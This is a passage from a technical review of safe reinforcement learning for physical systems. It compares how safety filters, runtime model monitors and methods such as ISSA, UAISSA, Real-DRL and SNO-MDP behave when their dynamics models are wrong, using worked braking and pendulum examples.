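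*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a related problem with a filter for a humanoid that operates electrical equipment. What the paper calls "constraint holds" occurred only on the real robot, possibly because the filter received exact geometry and joint positions in simulation. On hardware, it used estimated boxes around the equipment, the measured pose lagged behind the commanded one, and the human operator moved differently each time. Even in simulation, turning the equipment by 5° without updating the filter's geometry prevented the robot from completing its task.

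A small error can push the system outside the conditions where the error bound holds. The filter in *VLPSA* assumes that a robot arm follows the velocities it receives. In the simulated tests, the arm could touch the invisible edge of a simplified collision shape, which disturbed its motion enough to carry it into a real collision. A margin based on tracking error measured only while the arm moved freely would have been too small for this case.

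### Changing the system while the filter stays the same

The clearest way to study a mismatch is to change the system and keep the filter's model fixed. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning When to Act*, using agents that choose both an action and how long to hold it before measuring the state again. Long holds reduce communication but let errors build up.

Their filter predicts the angle q at the end of a hold of length τ as

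q + τq̇ + ½τ²q̈,

where q̇ is the present rate of change and q̈ the acceleration according to simplified linear equations. If the predicted angle exceeds a threshold, a backup controller takes over and holds its command for only the shortest permitted time. The threshold lies below the angle at which the backup would need more force than the motors can deliver. For the pendulum, the difference between the two angles is only 1.9°, while for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane it is 9°.

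The researchers then multiplied the real mass by 0.7 or 1.3 without changing the mass the filter assumed. For each condition, the table shows how often the filter intervened over 100 simulated episodes and the average hold.

| System | Filter active, 0.7 mass | Filter active, correct mass | Filter active, 1.3 mass | Average hold at 0.7 / 1 / 1.3 mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 30.5% | 0% | 5.0% | 0.246 / 0.396 / 0.349 s |
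| Cart with a pole | 13.9% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.201 / 0.317 / 0.309 s |
| Quadrotor | 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.14% | 0.284 / 0.290 / 0.291 s |

The pendulum stayed stable in all 100 episodes when its mass was 0.7 of the expected value. A given torque accelerates this lighter pendulum 43% more than the model assumes, so it swings further during a hold than the filter predicts. The filter intervened little in episodes that began near upright and repeatedly in those with larger starting angles.

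The backup remained reliable partly because its holds were short. The formula multiplies an error in q̈ by ½τ², so the error has 1/64 as much effect over 0.05 seconds as over 0.4 seconds. A classical method that also chose its holds from the nominal model but had no such filter failed on the pendulum and the cart at 0.7 of the mass.

In the RL-CBF test, a pendulum lighter than the modeled one was easier to keep safe, but here it was harder because the agent held each command for longer. So whether a parameter error is conservative depends on the controller as well as the system.

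Haroon and colleagues attribute the quadrotor's stability to its wider margin, which is plausible, although the quadrotor also differs from the pendulum in other ways. Their formal result covers the backup on the linearized system with the correct mass, so safety under a wrong mass is an experimental finding. Even with no failures in 100 episodes, the true failure rate could be almost 3% at 95% confidence.

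A low intervention rate can also mean that the filter isn't monitoring what a disturbance affects. Disturbing the quadrotor's thrust hardly changed the filter's activity. The disturbance affected the quadrotor's height, while the filter's main check monitored tilt.

Training on masses ranging from 0.6 to 1.4 times the nominal value cut the intervention rate for the light pendulum from 30.5% to zero, but it did not help the heavy one, whose rate was 6.4%. This training changes the policy but leaves the wrong mass in the filter, so the filter's predictions are no more accurate when an unusual state requires them.

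### Controllers that worked only in simulation

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained two controllers to balance a pendulum on a motorized cart. The cart had to stay within 0.2 m of the centre of its track and the pendulum within 0.2 radians of upright. One controller learned from detailed equations of the laboratory equipment, and the other from a common linear approximation that leaves out friction and some of the rotational inertia.

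Both controllers, one trained on the linear model and the other on the detailed model, balanced the pendulum in simulation. The linear-model controller also balanced it in a simulation using the detailed equations, although the cart went slightly past its 0.2 m limit. But on the real equipment, this controller failed in three of five runs. The pendulum fell within 5 seconds in one run, and the cart left the track after about 4 seconds in another and after almost 30 in a third. In the other two runs, the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The controller trained on the detailed model balanced the real pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees.

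Xu and Tran consider the linear model's omission of the cart's damping one of the probable main causes of the failure. In a sensitivity analysis of 12 parameters, damping ranked fifth in influence for the controller that failed, but only ninth for the other controller. However, the failing controller had handled the damping in the detailed simulation, so something both models lacked, such as sensor noise or delay, probably contributed too.

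To further test how fragile the controller was, the researchers used the detailed equations to run simulations from about 81,000 starting states. The controller trained on the linear model stabilized the system from 20% of them without exceeding the cart's limit, compared with 57% for the other controller. The researchers chose many of the states near earlier successes, so the percentages help compare the controllers but do not estimate how often either would succeed in a laboratory.

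In the second hardware case, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, trained a walking policy for a four-legged robot with Phy-DRL, an earlier method whose safety guarantee assumes a manageable gap between simulator and robot. They varied friction and delays during training to prepare the policy for that gap. On the real robot, the policy still violated its safety limits, and so did a version that continued to learn there.

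This comparison is less clean than the one with the cart because the task changed along with the dynamics. The simulated robot had to walk at 0.6 m/s and the real one at 0.35 m/s. The comparison still shows that varying some parameters in training doesn't protect against differences the designer didn't think to include.

### Checking a model before deployment

Conformance testing is the most direct way to measure ε. An engineer records a transition on the real system, runs the model from the same state with the same action, and compares the predicted next state with the recorded one. This test would have immediately exposed the wrong time step in ISSA's experiment, because the model predicted only a thousandth of the distance the robot actually moved.

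The largest difference found in such a test is only a lower bound on the true maximum, as with the steepest sampled slope. The test also has to include the actions on which safety depends, such as hard stops for the braking vehicle, because even a thousand gentle stops provide little evidence of how hard it can brake.

If the test finds an error, the engineer can adjust the model. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twin Calibration with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this for the manufacture of medicines in living cells, where experiments are so expensive that researchers often have no more than 10 to 20. They assume that the equations are known except for a list of parameters, such as those that determine how fast cells grow. The method repeats the following cycle:

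1. It fits the parameters to all the data so far.
2. It picks the next experiment where uncertainty about the parameters matters most for the reward.
3. It trains a policy in the updated twin, with a penalty for actions whose results are uncertain.

The researchers prove that if the parameter estimates converge to the true values, the policy converges to the best policy for the real system. They tested the method on simulated problems with up to 40 unknown parameters.

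This convergence result describes what happens as data accumulate, but it does not provide the bound a safety filter needs on the error after 20 experiments. The method also chooses experiments for their value to the reward, and on a vehicle the most informative experiment could be dangerous.

Calibration also depends on the equations having the right form. Suppose a vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² with cold brakes and 4 m/s² with hot ones, but the twin has only one braking parameter. Fitting that parameter to equal amounts of data from both conditions gives about 4.5 m/s². From 10 m/s, the twin stops in 11.1 m, while the vehicle with hot brakes needs 12.5 m. More data would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too high for hot brakes.

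*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* addresses the more limited question of whether new measurements can rule a model out. The method uses recorded data and a Lipschitz constant to compute upper and lower limits on the system's response at every input. It then checks whether any response within those limits, combined with any permitted noise, could have produced a new trajectory. If not, the recorded data and the new trajectory cannot come from the same system.

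Suppose half pressure on a brake pedal gives a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², and the deceleration changes by at most 1 m/s² for every 10 percentage points of pressure. At 60% pressure, it must then lie between 1.5 and 3.5 m/s². Without noise, a measurement of 4 m/s² would rule the model out. A measurement of 3.2 m/s² would be consistent with the model but would not confirm it, since many other systems would give the same value.

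This test can miss very large errors when data are scarce. In simulation, the researchers recorded vehicles steering towards the centre of their group, then generated 20 new trajectories from vehicles steering away from it. With the smallest datasets, the test did not rule out the wrong model on any of the 20 trajectories. It did so on more of them as the dataset grew towards its maximum of 208 points.

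Underestimating the Lipschitz constant in a safety proof makes an unsafe region look safe. In this test, an underestimate narrows the limits and may rule out a correct model, while an overestimate lets a wrong model pass. A cautious overestimate chosen for the proof is therefore unlikely to give a sensitive test.

### Checking a model during operation

A model that fits today may no longer fit after a month of wear, so some methods compare predictions with measurements while the system runs. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2016, derives such a check from a model with a safety proof. The check tests whether the model allows each observed change of state and switches to a safe fallback if it doesn't. For the vehicle, a similar check would flag a speed of 9.6 m/s after 0.1 seconds of full braking from 10 m/s, because the model predicts 9.5 m/s.

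Such a direct comparison is harder when the model predicts probabilities. If a model gives a wheel a 10% chance of slipping, a single slip doesn't contradict it. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores every prediction and averages the scores. One option is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. A step without a slip scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and a slip scores 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. The average approaches 0.18 if the wheel really slips 10% of the time, and 0.50 if it slips 30% of the time.

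The monitor reports an interval around the observed average. With a probability the user picks, this interval contains the true expected score at every moment of the run, however long it lasts. The guarantee requires almost no assumptions about the system, but it covers only the predictions made so far.

A score of 0.50 is hard to interpret alone, because even a perfect model scores badly on an unpredictable system. A second version of the monitor therefore compares two models on the same observations. Henzinger and colleagues tested it on eight standard examples with discrete states, comparing deliberately corrupted models with the correct one. The monitor detected severe corruption after 29 to 52 observations on average. For milder corruption, it needed 71 to 105 observations in five examples and had reached no result after 1,000 in the other three. In practice, nobody has the correct model,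 so a user would have to choose another trusted reference.

A third version gives more weight to errors that matter for safety. In one of the paper's examples, the model contains a group of safe states that the system can never leave, the discrete counterpart of a forward invariant set. The model gives the system a 90% chance of staying safe forever, but the real system can leave the group, and its chance is zero. An unexpected move out of the group invalidates the safety claim, but one between states inside it is harmless. The monitor detected the wrong model earlier with extra weight on moves out of the group than it did without weighting.

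The same distinction applies to the braking vehicle. Mispredicting its speed 200 m from the wall or underestimating its brakes hardly matters for safety. A monitor that averages all errors could give a good score despite dangerous errors near the wall, because the vehicle spends most of its time far from it.

### What a monitor can miss

Every monitor of this kind can detect a model error only if the error affects the system's observed behavior. As with the worn brakes, that may not happen until the error matters. A model that is wrong about ice makes correct predictions all summer, and no statistical method can find the error from the summer data alone. An engineer can sometimes get the necessary data early, for instance by braking hard while the wall is still far away.

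An alarm may also come too late. Suppose the vehicle coasts at speed v for t seconds while the monitor collects enough evidence, and then brakes at rate b. To stop in time, it needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2b).

A vehicle moving at 10 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 m to stop, plus 10 m for every second of delay before braking. If a monitor took ten measurements a second and needed 29 of them to raise an alarm, the vehicle would need 41.5 m. The alarm is useful only if the safety index already includes the extra 29 m.

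The published figures do not always show whether a warning comes early enough. *TAIL-Safe* gives its warning time as 410 milliseconds in one place and 23 milliseconds before failure in another, without explaining the difference. The robot receives a new command every 50 milliseconds, so a 410-millisecond warning leaves time for about eight corrections, but a 23-millisecond warning may leave time for none.

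A patch of ice under a robot's foot gives no gradual warning, unlike the fan in Fisac and colleagues' flights. Safety then depends on how much error the controller can tolerate before anyone detects it.

### Learning on the real system

Mao and colleagues designed Real-DRL to learn on the real system, so its data come from the right dynamics from the start. A learning agent called the "student" controls the robot while its state is inside an inner region. When the state reaches the edge of that region, a "teacher" controller based on physical equations takes over and steers it back inside. The student also learns from the teacher's corrections, and the closer the robot is to its limits, the more of these corrections go into each round of training.

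The space between the inner region and the actual safety limits gives the robot time to measure its state, compute an action and move its motors.

The teacher's proof allows for a model error of limited size. At each takeover, the teacher updates a linear model from the latest measurements and computes a controller for it. Let V measure the squared distance from the state that the teacher is aiming for. In each step, the controller multiplies V by at most a factor α below 1, and the model error adds at most an amount m:

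Vₜ₊₁ ≤ αVₜ + m.

If this continues, V settles at no more than m/(1 − α). With α = 0.9 and m = 0.01, the limit is 0.1. Errors add up here as they do in the long forecasts, but feedback keeps the sum bounded. The proof requires the limit to be small enough for the robot to return to the inner region.

The user therefore still has to assume a bound on the model error. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail in snow squalls or natural disasters, and they add a check that estimates the error during operation. If the error exceeds the bound, the system computes an extra action to compensate. This compensation requires spare force, which the worn brakes would not have during full braking.

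Real-DRL kept the real four-legged robot within its limits, while the policies from the simulator did not. The researchers switched the teacher off in episodes 1 and 20 to test the student alone. By episode 20, after 300 seconds of training, the student walked safely. With the teacher available, the robot also coped with kicks, side pushes, computing faults and loads of about 1.8 kg dropped on its back, none of which had occurred in the student's training. These were demonstrations of selected combinations, so they do not give a failure rate.

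A second test used a simulated landscape with uneven ground and unexpected ice. Two other methods with a physics-based backup controller failed, one with a fall and the other with a collision. The teacher alone completed the route in 55.5 seconds and the full system in 45.3 seconds, both without a fall or a collision. These results support updating the backup's model at each takeover, although the published table shows only one result per method.

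Real-DRL reacts only when the state reaches the edge of the inner region. Mao and colleagues say it should also warn of danger further ahead, and suggest reachability methods for this. Such a warning would require forecasting many steps ahead, and therefore a bound on how fast the model's errors grow.

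## How do the methods compare when their assumptions are set side by side?

Real-DRL relies on physical equations, fresh measurements and an assumed error bound, so a label such as "white-box" or "learned" would describe only part of it. Researchers still tend to use such labels when they compare methods. Zhao and colleagues' 2023 survey gives each method a single short entry for its assumption. This classification is a useful starting point, but several entries do not match the requirements in the original papers.

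### The survey's classification

Zhao and colleagues first separate safety during training from safety after convergence. They also distinguish hierarchical agents, in which a safety layer corrects the learning agent's proposals, from end-to-end agents, in which one policy makes every decision. They then sort the hierarchical methods that protect training by the model they use:

- White-box: ShieldNN, RTS and the reachability framework of Fisac and colleagues.
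- Black-box: ISSA.
- Learned: the linear safety layer, MIND, UAISSA and Recovery RL, although Recovery RL learns to estimate danger and not the dynamics.

Zhao and colleagues' main claim is that every safety guarantee depends on assumptions about the system. If researchers have equations for the dynamics or a perfect simulator, they can prove safety fairly directly, but only for limited kinds of system. If they have only recorded transitions, the guarantee is probabilistic. Methods that assume very little, such as Lagrangian methods, work on the widest range of systems but provide no state-wise guarantee. Zhao and colleagues say theory is hard to derive for snake robots and humanoids.

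Methods that assume less about the dynamics can generally handle more kinds of system, but not necessarily systems with more state variables. UAISSA assumes less than ISSA because it works without a simulator. But it needs a grid over the whole state space, which limits it to a few variables, while ISSA ran on a simulated robot with 12 actuators.

### Where the labels and the papers disagree

Overlapping groups of researchers have described the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues in three different ways. The survey lists the method's assumptions as Lipschitz dynamics and a default safe policy. In the 2024 paper on ISSA, Zhao and colleagues write that it needs "explicit knowledge of the system dynamics". In the appendix on UAISSA, Zhao and colleagues classify it as a method that learns the dynamics online.

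The original method starts from a known part of the dynamics and learns its error. The known part may be badly wrong, because the proof needs only Lipschitz continuity and a calibrated model of the known part plus the error. The ISSA paper therefore overstates what the method assumes. The survey understates it by leaving out the calibrated model and the Lyapunov function.

A designer could even set the known part to zero, but the error bars may then have to be much wider, because the multiplier β can never be smaller than the norm of the function the Gaussian process has to learn. Suppose a vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² and the equations predict 5. The Gaussian process has to learn an error of 1 with the equations, or the full 4 without them. If the two functions have the same shape, the norm is four times as large in the second case. The designer would also need another source for the initial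 safe policy and the Lyapunov function, which Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest deriving from the known part.

RL-CBF, which also adds a learned error to known equations, is just as hard to classify. The survey puts it among the methods that are safe only after convergence, although RL-CBF's theorem covers every step and the pendulum it controlled stayed within the limit throughout training. The UAISSA appendix lists it both with the methods that are given a model and with those that learn one.

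"Black-box" also has more than one meaning. The survey uses it for a digital twin in one part, but says in another that it requires "access to the target system", which can be costly or risky. The ISSA paper also counts a neural network fitted to data as a black box. The proof for the same filter can therefore apply to a twin, a real robot or a network, depending on which one the filter queries. This may explain why the ISSA paper describes black-box models as "usually available" while the UAISSA paper describes them as "hard to obtain in practice", since it is much easier to build a model that returns a next state than one that returns the right next state.

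UAISSA is labelled "learned", but it needs more specific data than that label suggests. Zhao and colleagues cite public driving datasets such as nuScenes to show that transitions are easy to obtain. These datasets are recordings of traffic, whereas the proof requires a suitable action from every grid state, including states just before a crash.

### Two methods that know the transitions but not the hazards

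The survey also lists two end-to-end methods, SafeExpOpt-MDP and SNO-MDP, as black-box, but they solve almost the opposite problem from ISSA. ISSA assumes the hazards' locations are known and queries a simulator to find out where an action leads, whereas SafeExpOpt-MDP and SNO-MDP assume the result of every action is known and have to learn which states are safe.

The main example is a Mars rover on a grid. In each step, the rover stays where it is or moves up, down, left or right. It must avoid slopes steeper than 25 degrees but does not know in advance where they are. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) treats only the reward and safety of each state as unknown, and its SafeExpOpt-MDP plans with the transition function f. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020)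 lists f among the inputs of SNO-MDP.

Both methods use a Gaussian process to predict a safety value g(s), which must stay at or above a threshold. Let l(s′) be the low end of the error bar at a state s′ that the rover has already certified. Another state s passes the safety test if

l(s′) − L·distance(s, s′) ≥ threshold.

If l(s′) is 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 and L is 0.1 per metre, every state within 3 m of s′ passes. This L is a Lipschitz constant of the safety value across the terrain and does not describe how the rover moves.

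The rover could get stuck in a state that passes this test, so both papers add two conditions from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016). The rover must be able to reach the new state in one step from a certified state, and it must have a route back through states that pass the test. A basin with a gentle floor fails the second condition if the rover could enter it but never leave.

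The methods use f to check these routes. If a wheel slips and the command "up" moves the rover one cell to the right, the rover may enter a cell it never certified, and the proofs do not allow for this. Berkenkamp and colleagues also note that the 2016 method requires an accurate model of the system.

The methods are "black-box" in the narrow sense that they only have to evaluate f. But with finitely many states, the difference between white-box and black-box disappears, because querying every action in every state reveals f completely. For the Mars map used for SNO-MDP, which had 1,200 cells and five actions, this would take 6,000 queries.

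The two methods differ mainly in how they explore. SafeExpOpt-MDP estimates future reward twice, once as if all uncertain states were safe and once as if they were all unsafe. It prioritises states where the two estimates differ most, because learning whether those states are safe could change the reward a lot. SNO-MDP first enlarges the certified region and then collects reward inside it. An optional rule stops the enlargement early if the agent would stay inside the region even with rewards assumed to be high outside it and low inside it.

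SNO-MDP also has the stronger safety guarantee. Wachi and Sui prove that, with a chosen probability, every state the agent visits is safe. The earlier paper by Wachi and colleagues gives a separate probability of safety for each state.

On the Mars map, SNO-MDP with early stopping earned 78% of the reward of an agent that knew the safety and reward functions beforehand. A variant without the proof of near-optimal reward earned 81%. SafeExpOpt-MDP earned 59%, SNO-MDP without early stopping 49%, and the 2016 method, which ignores reward, 34%. None of them took an unsafe action. Both papers set β to 2 in their experiments, which in their formula means the error bars extend only about 1.4 standard deviations on each side. The theorem for SNO-MDP requires a width that depends on the norm of the safety function, so the absence of unsafe actions in these experiments does not test the theorem.

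### Why access runs in only one direction

A user with equations can turn them into a simulator by stepping them forward in code. A user with a simulator can start it in any state, try any action and record the transition, and can build UAISSA's grid this way without crashing a real system. So a user with equations can run most of the methods, and a user with a simulator can run all those that need only queries or samples.

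Logs cannot replace a simulator, because the user cannot infer from them what happens in an unvisited state without assuming something about how abruptly the system can respond. A simulator also cannot replace an explicit model of the dynamics, because it returns next states but not the rule that produces them.

At a single state, a simulator can come close to replacing the equations. For the vehicle 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, with h = d − v²/10, coasting for a millisecond in the simulator lowers h by 0.010 m, while braking at 1 m/s² for the same time lowers it by 0.008 m. If the effect is proportional to the braking rate, each m/s² of braking reduces the fall by 0.002 m, so it takes 5 m/s² to keep h from falling. These two queries recover the inequality that the quadratic program uses, but only for this state. Equations give the inequality for every state and also establish the proportionality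 that the simulator calculation assumes.

Logs come from the machine itself, so they are often closer to the real system than equations or simulators, which are built on somebody's beliefs about it. If a user fills UAISSA's grid from a simulator, the error bars describe the simulator, and the guarantee applies to the real robot only if the simulator is right.

### Ten methods compared

In the table, "certain" and "probable" describe the guarantee when all the assumptions hold.

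| Method | What the user must supply | Regularity assumed | What the proof is about | Guarantee | What limits scaling | If the main assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier-function filter of Ames and colleagues | Control-affine equations, actuator limits, a valid h | Lipschitz equations | The equations | Certain | Finding h | The prescribed action may come too late |
| Reachability framework of Fisac and colleagues | Nominal equations, a disturbance bound | Lipschitz equations, a suitable Gaussian process | The real system, if its error stays within the bound | Certain for a true bound, probable for a learned one | Grid over states | The safe set is too large, though monitoring may help |
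| RL-CBF | Control-affine nominal equations, a valid h | A suitable Gaussian process | The real system, if the error bars hold | Probable | Finding h, fitting the Gaussian process | The forecast of h is too optimistic |
| ISSA | An exact simulator, motion limits | Bounded, Lipschitz dynamics in the 2021 proof | The simulator | Certain | Number of queries | An action that is safe in simulation may be unsafe |
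| Method of Berkenkamp and colleagues | Partial model, Lyapunov function, initial safe policy, Lipschitz constants | Lipschitz dynamics and policy | The real system, if the error bars hold | Probable, for the whole run | Grid over states | The certified region may be too large |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP and SNO-MDP | All transitions, a safe start, a Lipschitz constant for safety | Smooth safety function | The real system, if the transitions are exact | Probable, per state or for the whole run | Finite list of states | The agent may enter an uncertified state |
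| UAISSA | Transitions from every grid state, Lipschitz constants, β | Lipschitz dynamics, a suitable Gaussian process | The real system, if the error bars hold | Probable, per step | Grid over states | The upper limit on φ may be too low |
| MIND | A neural network model | Known bounds on the network's slopes | The network | Certain | Number of ReLU units, samples for the index | An action that is safe for the network may be unsafe |
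| Linear safety layer | Recorded transitions, a safety signal | Signal linear in the action | No proof for the real system | None | Several limits that matter at once | The correction may be too small |
| CPO and PPO-Lagrangian | A cost signal, tolerance for violations | None on the dynamics | Average cost, for CPO only | None for single steps | Amount of training | Not applicable |

The barrier-function filter, ISSA and MIND guarantee safety with certainty because their proofs use a model in place of the system. The theorems don't account for the user's doubt about that model. An engineer who is 90% sure that a twin is accurate enough for ISSA can be at least 90% sure of safety. If the same engineer is 95% sure that a Gaussian process suits the robot, and its guarantee holds with 99% probability for the whole run, the engineer can be at least 94% sure of safety, so the probabilistic guarantee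 is the better one in this case.

The grids are another reason to qualify the survey's claim about scale. Both a method that starts from equations and methods that learn from data use them, because each has to extend a result from finitely many states to all the others. Removing this limit on scale would require a better way to cover the state space.

### When one method can rewind and the others cannot

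In the Safety Gym tests, only ISSA could try actions in the test environment and then rewind it. With ten search directions and eight queries in each, one correction takes 80 simulated steps. Learning curves plotted against training steps omit these simulated steps. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had to learn from collisions that counted as violations, whereas ISSA's collisions in rewound trials are not counted.

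The published comparison of ISSA with CPO combines the benefit of the safety index with that of the simulator. A fairer baseline would use the same simulator to look one step ahead and reject any action that leads directly to a collision. It would probably avoid many violations, but not those that are already unavoidable one step before they happen. The difference between this baseline and ISSA would show how much the safety index contributes.

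UAISSA also had a head start, because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had nothing like its million recorded transitions.

The Mars experiments are better in this respect because all the methods planned with known transitions and had to discover the hazards. Wachi and colleagues replaced the planning algorithm in an older rival so that all the methods used the same one. They list the agents that knew the safety or reward function separately, to show how much reward was possible. ISSA's result is most informative if read the same way, as what a filter can achieve with a perfect simulator.

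A more useful benchmark would give every method the same simulator with a realistic error, such as the wrong mass. It would also report the number of queries and count every violation, including those during data collection.

### Are learned dynamics the most promising route?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that learning the dynamics is the most promising way to relax the assumptions, if researchers can reduce model mismatch. They argue that equations are rarely available outside controlled settings, that black-box access can be expensive or dangerous, and that Lipschitz continuity is hard to verify.

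The conclusion only partly follows. Learning removes the need for complete equations or a simulator, but UAISSA and the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues still assume Lipschitz continuity. Meeting the condition about mismatch is also most of the problem. Zhao and colleagues suggest watching for changes in properties such as the Lipschitz constant, even after training. This could reveal when a model has become wrong, although sampled slopes can't confirm its accuracy.

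A later review, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025), gives more weight to prior knowledge. Kushwaha and Biron find it intuitive that a method with a model can offer stronger guarantees. They write that when knowledge of the system is missing or imperfect, the key difficulty is finding a suitable Lyapunov function. A model can help identify a candidate, but how to find one without a model remains an open question.

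Their review also suggests that many researchers use a different approach. It lists six methods from 2025 that use Lyapunov functions. Five add the Lyapunov condition to the reward, the training loss or the constraints on the policy, and the sixth uses the agent's own estimate of future reward as the Lyapunov function. The table describes only one of the six as model-based. Such training can use recorded transitions alone, because the change in a Lyapunov function V over one step is V(s′) − V(s). But as with SABLAS, a low training loss does not prove that the condition holds outside the data.

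Test results are stronger evidence for learning than for guarantees based on it. The learned filter of Wang and colleagues did better on the race track than barrier functions derived from the equations, but in Safety Gym the linear safety layer usually did worse than methods with no dynamics model. The robot-arm filter of Knoedler and colleagues shows that simulators have become more practical since the survey.

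The best-supported option is to learn only the error of a known model. Fisac, Cheng, Berkenkamp and their colleagues all did this and obtained probabilistic guarantees about the real system. Discarding usable equations to learn everything from data makes safety harder to prove without improving it.

### What to check before choosing a method

For methods that use equations, the numbers that limit control deserve the most attention. An engineer should measure the strongest braking available with hot, worn brakes on the worst surface the vehicle will meet, then use those measurements to confirm that a safe action exists everywhere on the boundary. Tests should include the highest permitted speed. The filter can use an ordinary quadratic program only if the equations are control-affine.

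The owner of a digital twin should check whether it reproduces friction and contact, then replay recorded emergency stops in it. The filter's margin must exceed the largest error found. Speed is easier to check. If the robot acts every 0.1 seconds and each query takes a millisecond, a search can run 80 queries between actions but not 160, unless the computer runs them in parallel.

A method that has only logs is limited mainly by the actions missing from them. Suppose a year of records from a delivery vehicle contains no brake command above 40%, which produced a deceleration of 2 m/s², and that deceleration changes by at most 1 m/s² for every 10 percentage points of brake command. At full command, the deceleration could then be anywhere between −4 and 8 m/s², so the data do not prove that the vehicle would slow down. A safety proof can rely only on the recorded 2 m/s², so the vehicle must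 stay at least 25 m from a wall when moving at 10 m/s, even if its brakes could stop it in 10 m. Recording a few hard stops on an empty test track would reduce that distance, but more records of ordinary driving would not.
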